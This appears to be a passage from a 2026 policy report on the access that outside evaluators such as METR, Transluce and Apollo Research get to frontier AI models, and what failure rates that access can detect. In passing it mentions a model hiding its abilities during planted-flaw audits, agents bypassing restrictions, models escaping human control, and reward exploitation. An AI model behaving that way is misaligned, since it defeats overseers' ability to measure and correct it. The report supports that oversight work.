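Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of this new access useful. Access doesn't guarantee that auditors will find a flaw. In the planted-flaw experiments, a team that could read a model's activations still cleared a model that was hiding its abilities. If readers know only that six people spent six weeks inside a company and found nothing serious, they can't put an upper limit on any failure rate. They also need to know what the team examined and how often its methods catch that kind of flaw.

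Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators try to verify or falsify. More specific claims make the work easier to plan. Verifying that agents try to bypass a restriction in fewer than one run in 100,000 requires about 300,000 independent runs with no attempts and a judge of known sensitivity, whereas a claim that a model is "well aligned" doesn't imply any sample size. Apollo Research also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if developers ignore the findings.

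Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditing. She writes that companies don't usually make structured claims that an outsider could cleanly check, and that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. On this view, the term "auditing" implies a standard that doesn't yet exist, and evaluators should mainly make evidence public for now so that other researchers can argue about it. Heavy redaction defeats that purpose even when the evaluators have seen everything.

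Repeating a test can make a private result more credible. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A developer could let a second team run the same program on the same model without publishing either team's data. It could also include unannounced copies of the model with planted flaws and publish how many the assessors found.

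### What developers and the European Union have granted

The terms of access changed quickly during 2026. In the February and March exercise, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

Some later work involved much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, although it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Reviewers with this kind of access can find faults in a company's reasoning, but they can't independently measure a failure rate because they can't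 query the model or sample transcripts.

Anthropic announced broader terms on 15 October 2026. It had committed to embedded evaluators in September and had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

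Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's publications. It can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. But for the assessment that METR published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

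The reported terms don't specify a query volume or mention token probabilities, gradients or weights. Access comparable to the risk staff's might include all three, but only if the risk staff have them. An outsider therefore can't calculate what failure rate METR's team could detect.

OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to the company's announcement, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible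 because he sees those commitments as weaker than Altman's pledge.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's internal alignment evaluations, including how well they capture deception, manipulation and attempts to exploit errors in a model's reward. The review could show whether the evaluations are any good, which may be more useful than another million queries of the kind OpenAI already sends. But the pilot's subject and length don't indicate how many queries Transluce can make, or whether it can see token probabilities, gradients or weights.

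According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists logits, activations and gradients among its examples of adequate access. A developer could provide all of these through an interface without handing over the weights. But "adequate" doesn't specify a number of queries. An auditor with access to every gradient but only 1,000 queries still couldn't show by random sampling that a model fails less than about once in 330 queries.

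Signing the code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself is binding, and its Article 92 allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Neither METR nor OpenAI's four assessors have this power, because their access depends on agreements with the companies and can end when those agreements expire.

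| Arrangement | Query volume | Token probabilities | Gradients | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported terms for METR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI's pilot with Transluce | Not indicated by the scope | Not indicated by the scope | Not indicated by the scope | Not indicated by the scope |
| EU code of practice | No number implied by "adequate" | Yes, through logits | Yes, as an example | Not needed for the examples above |
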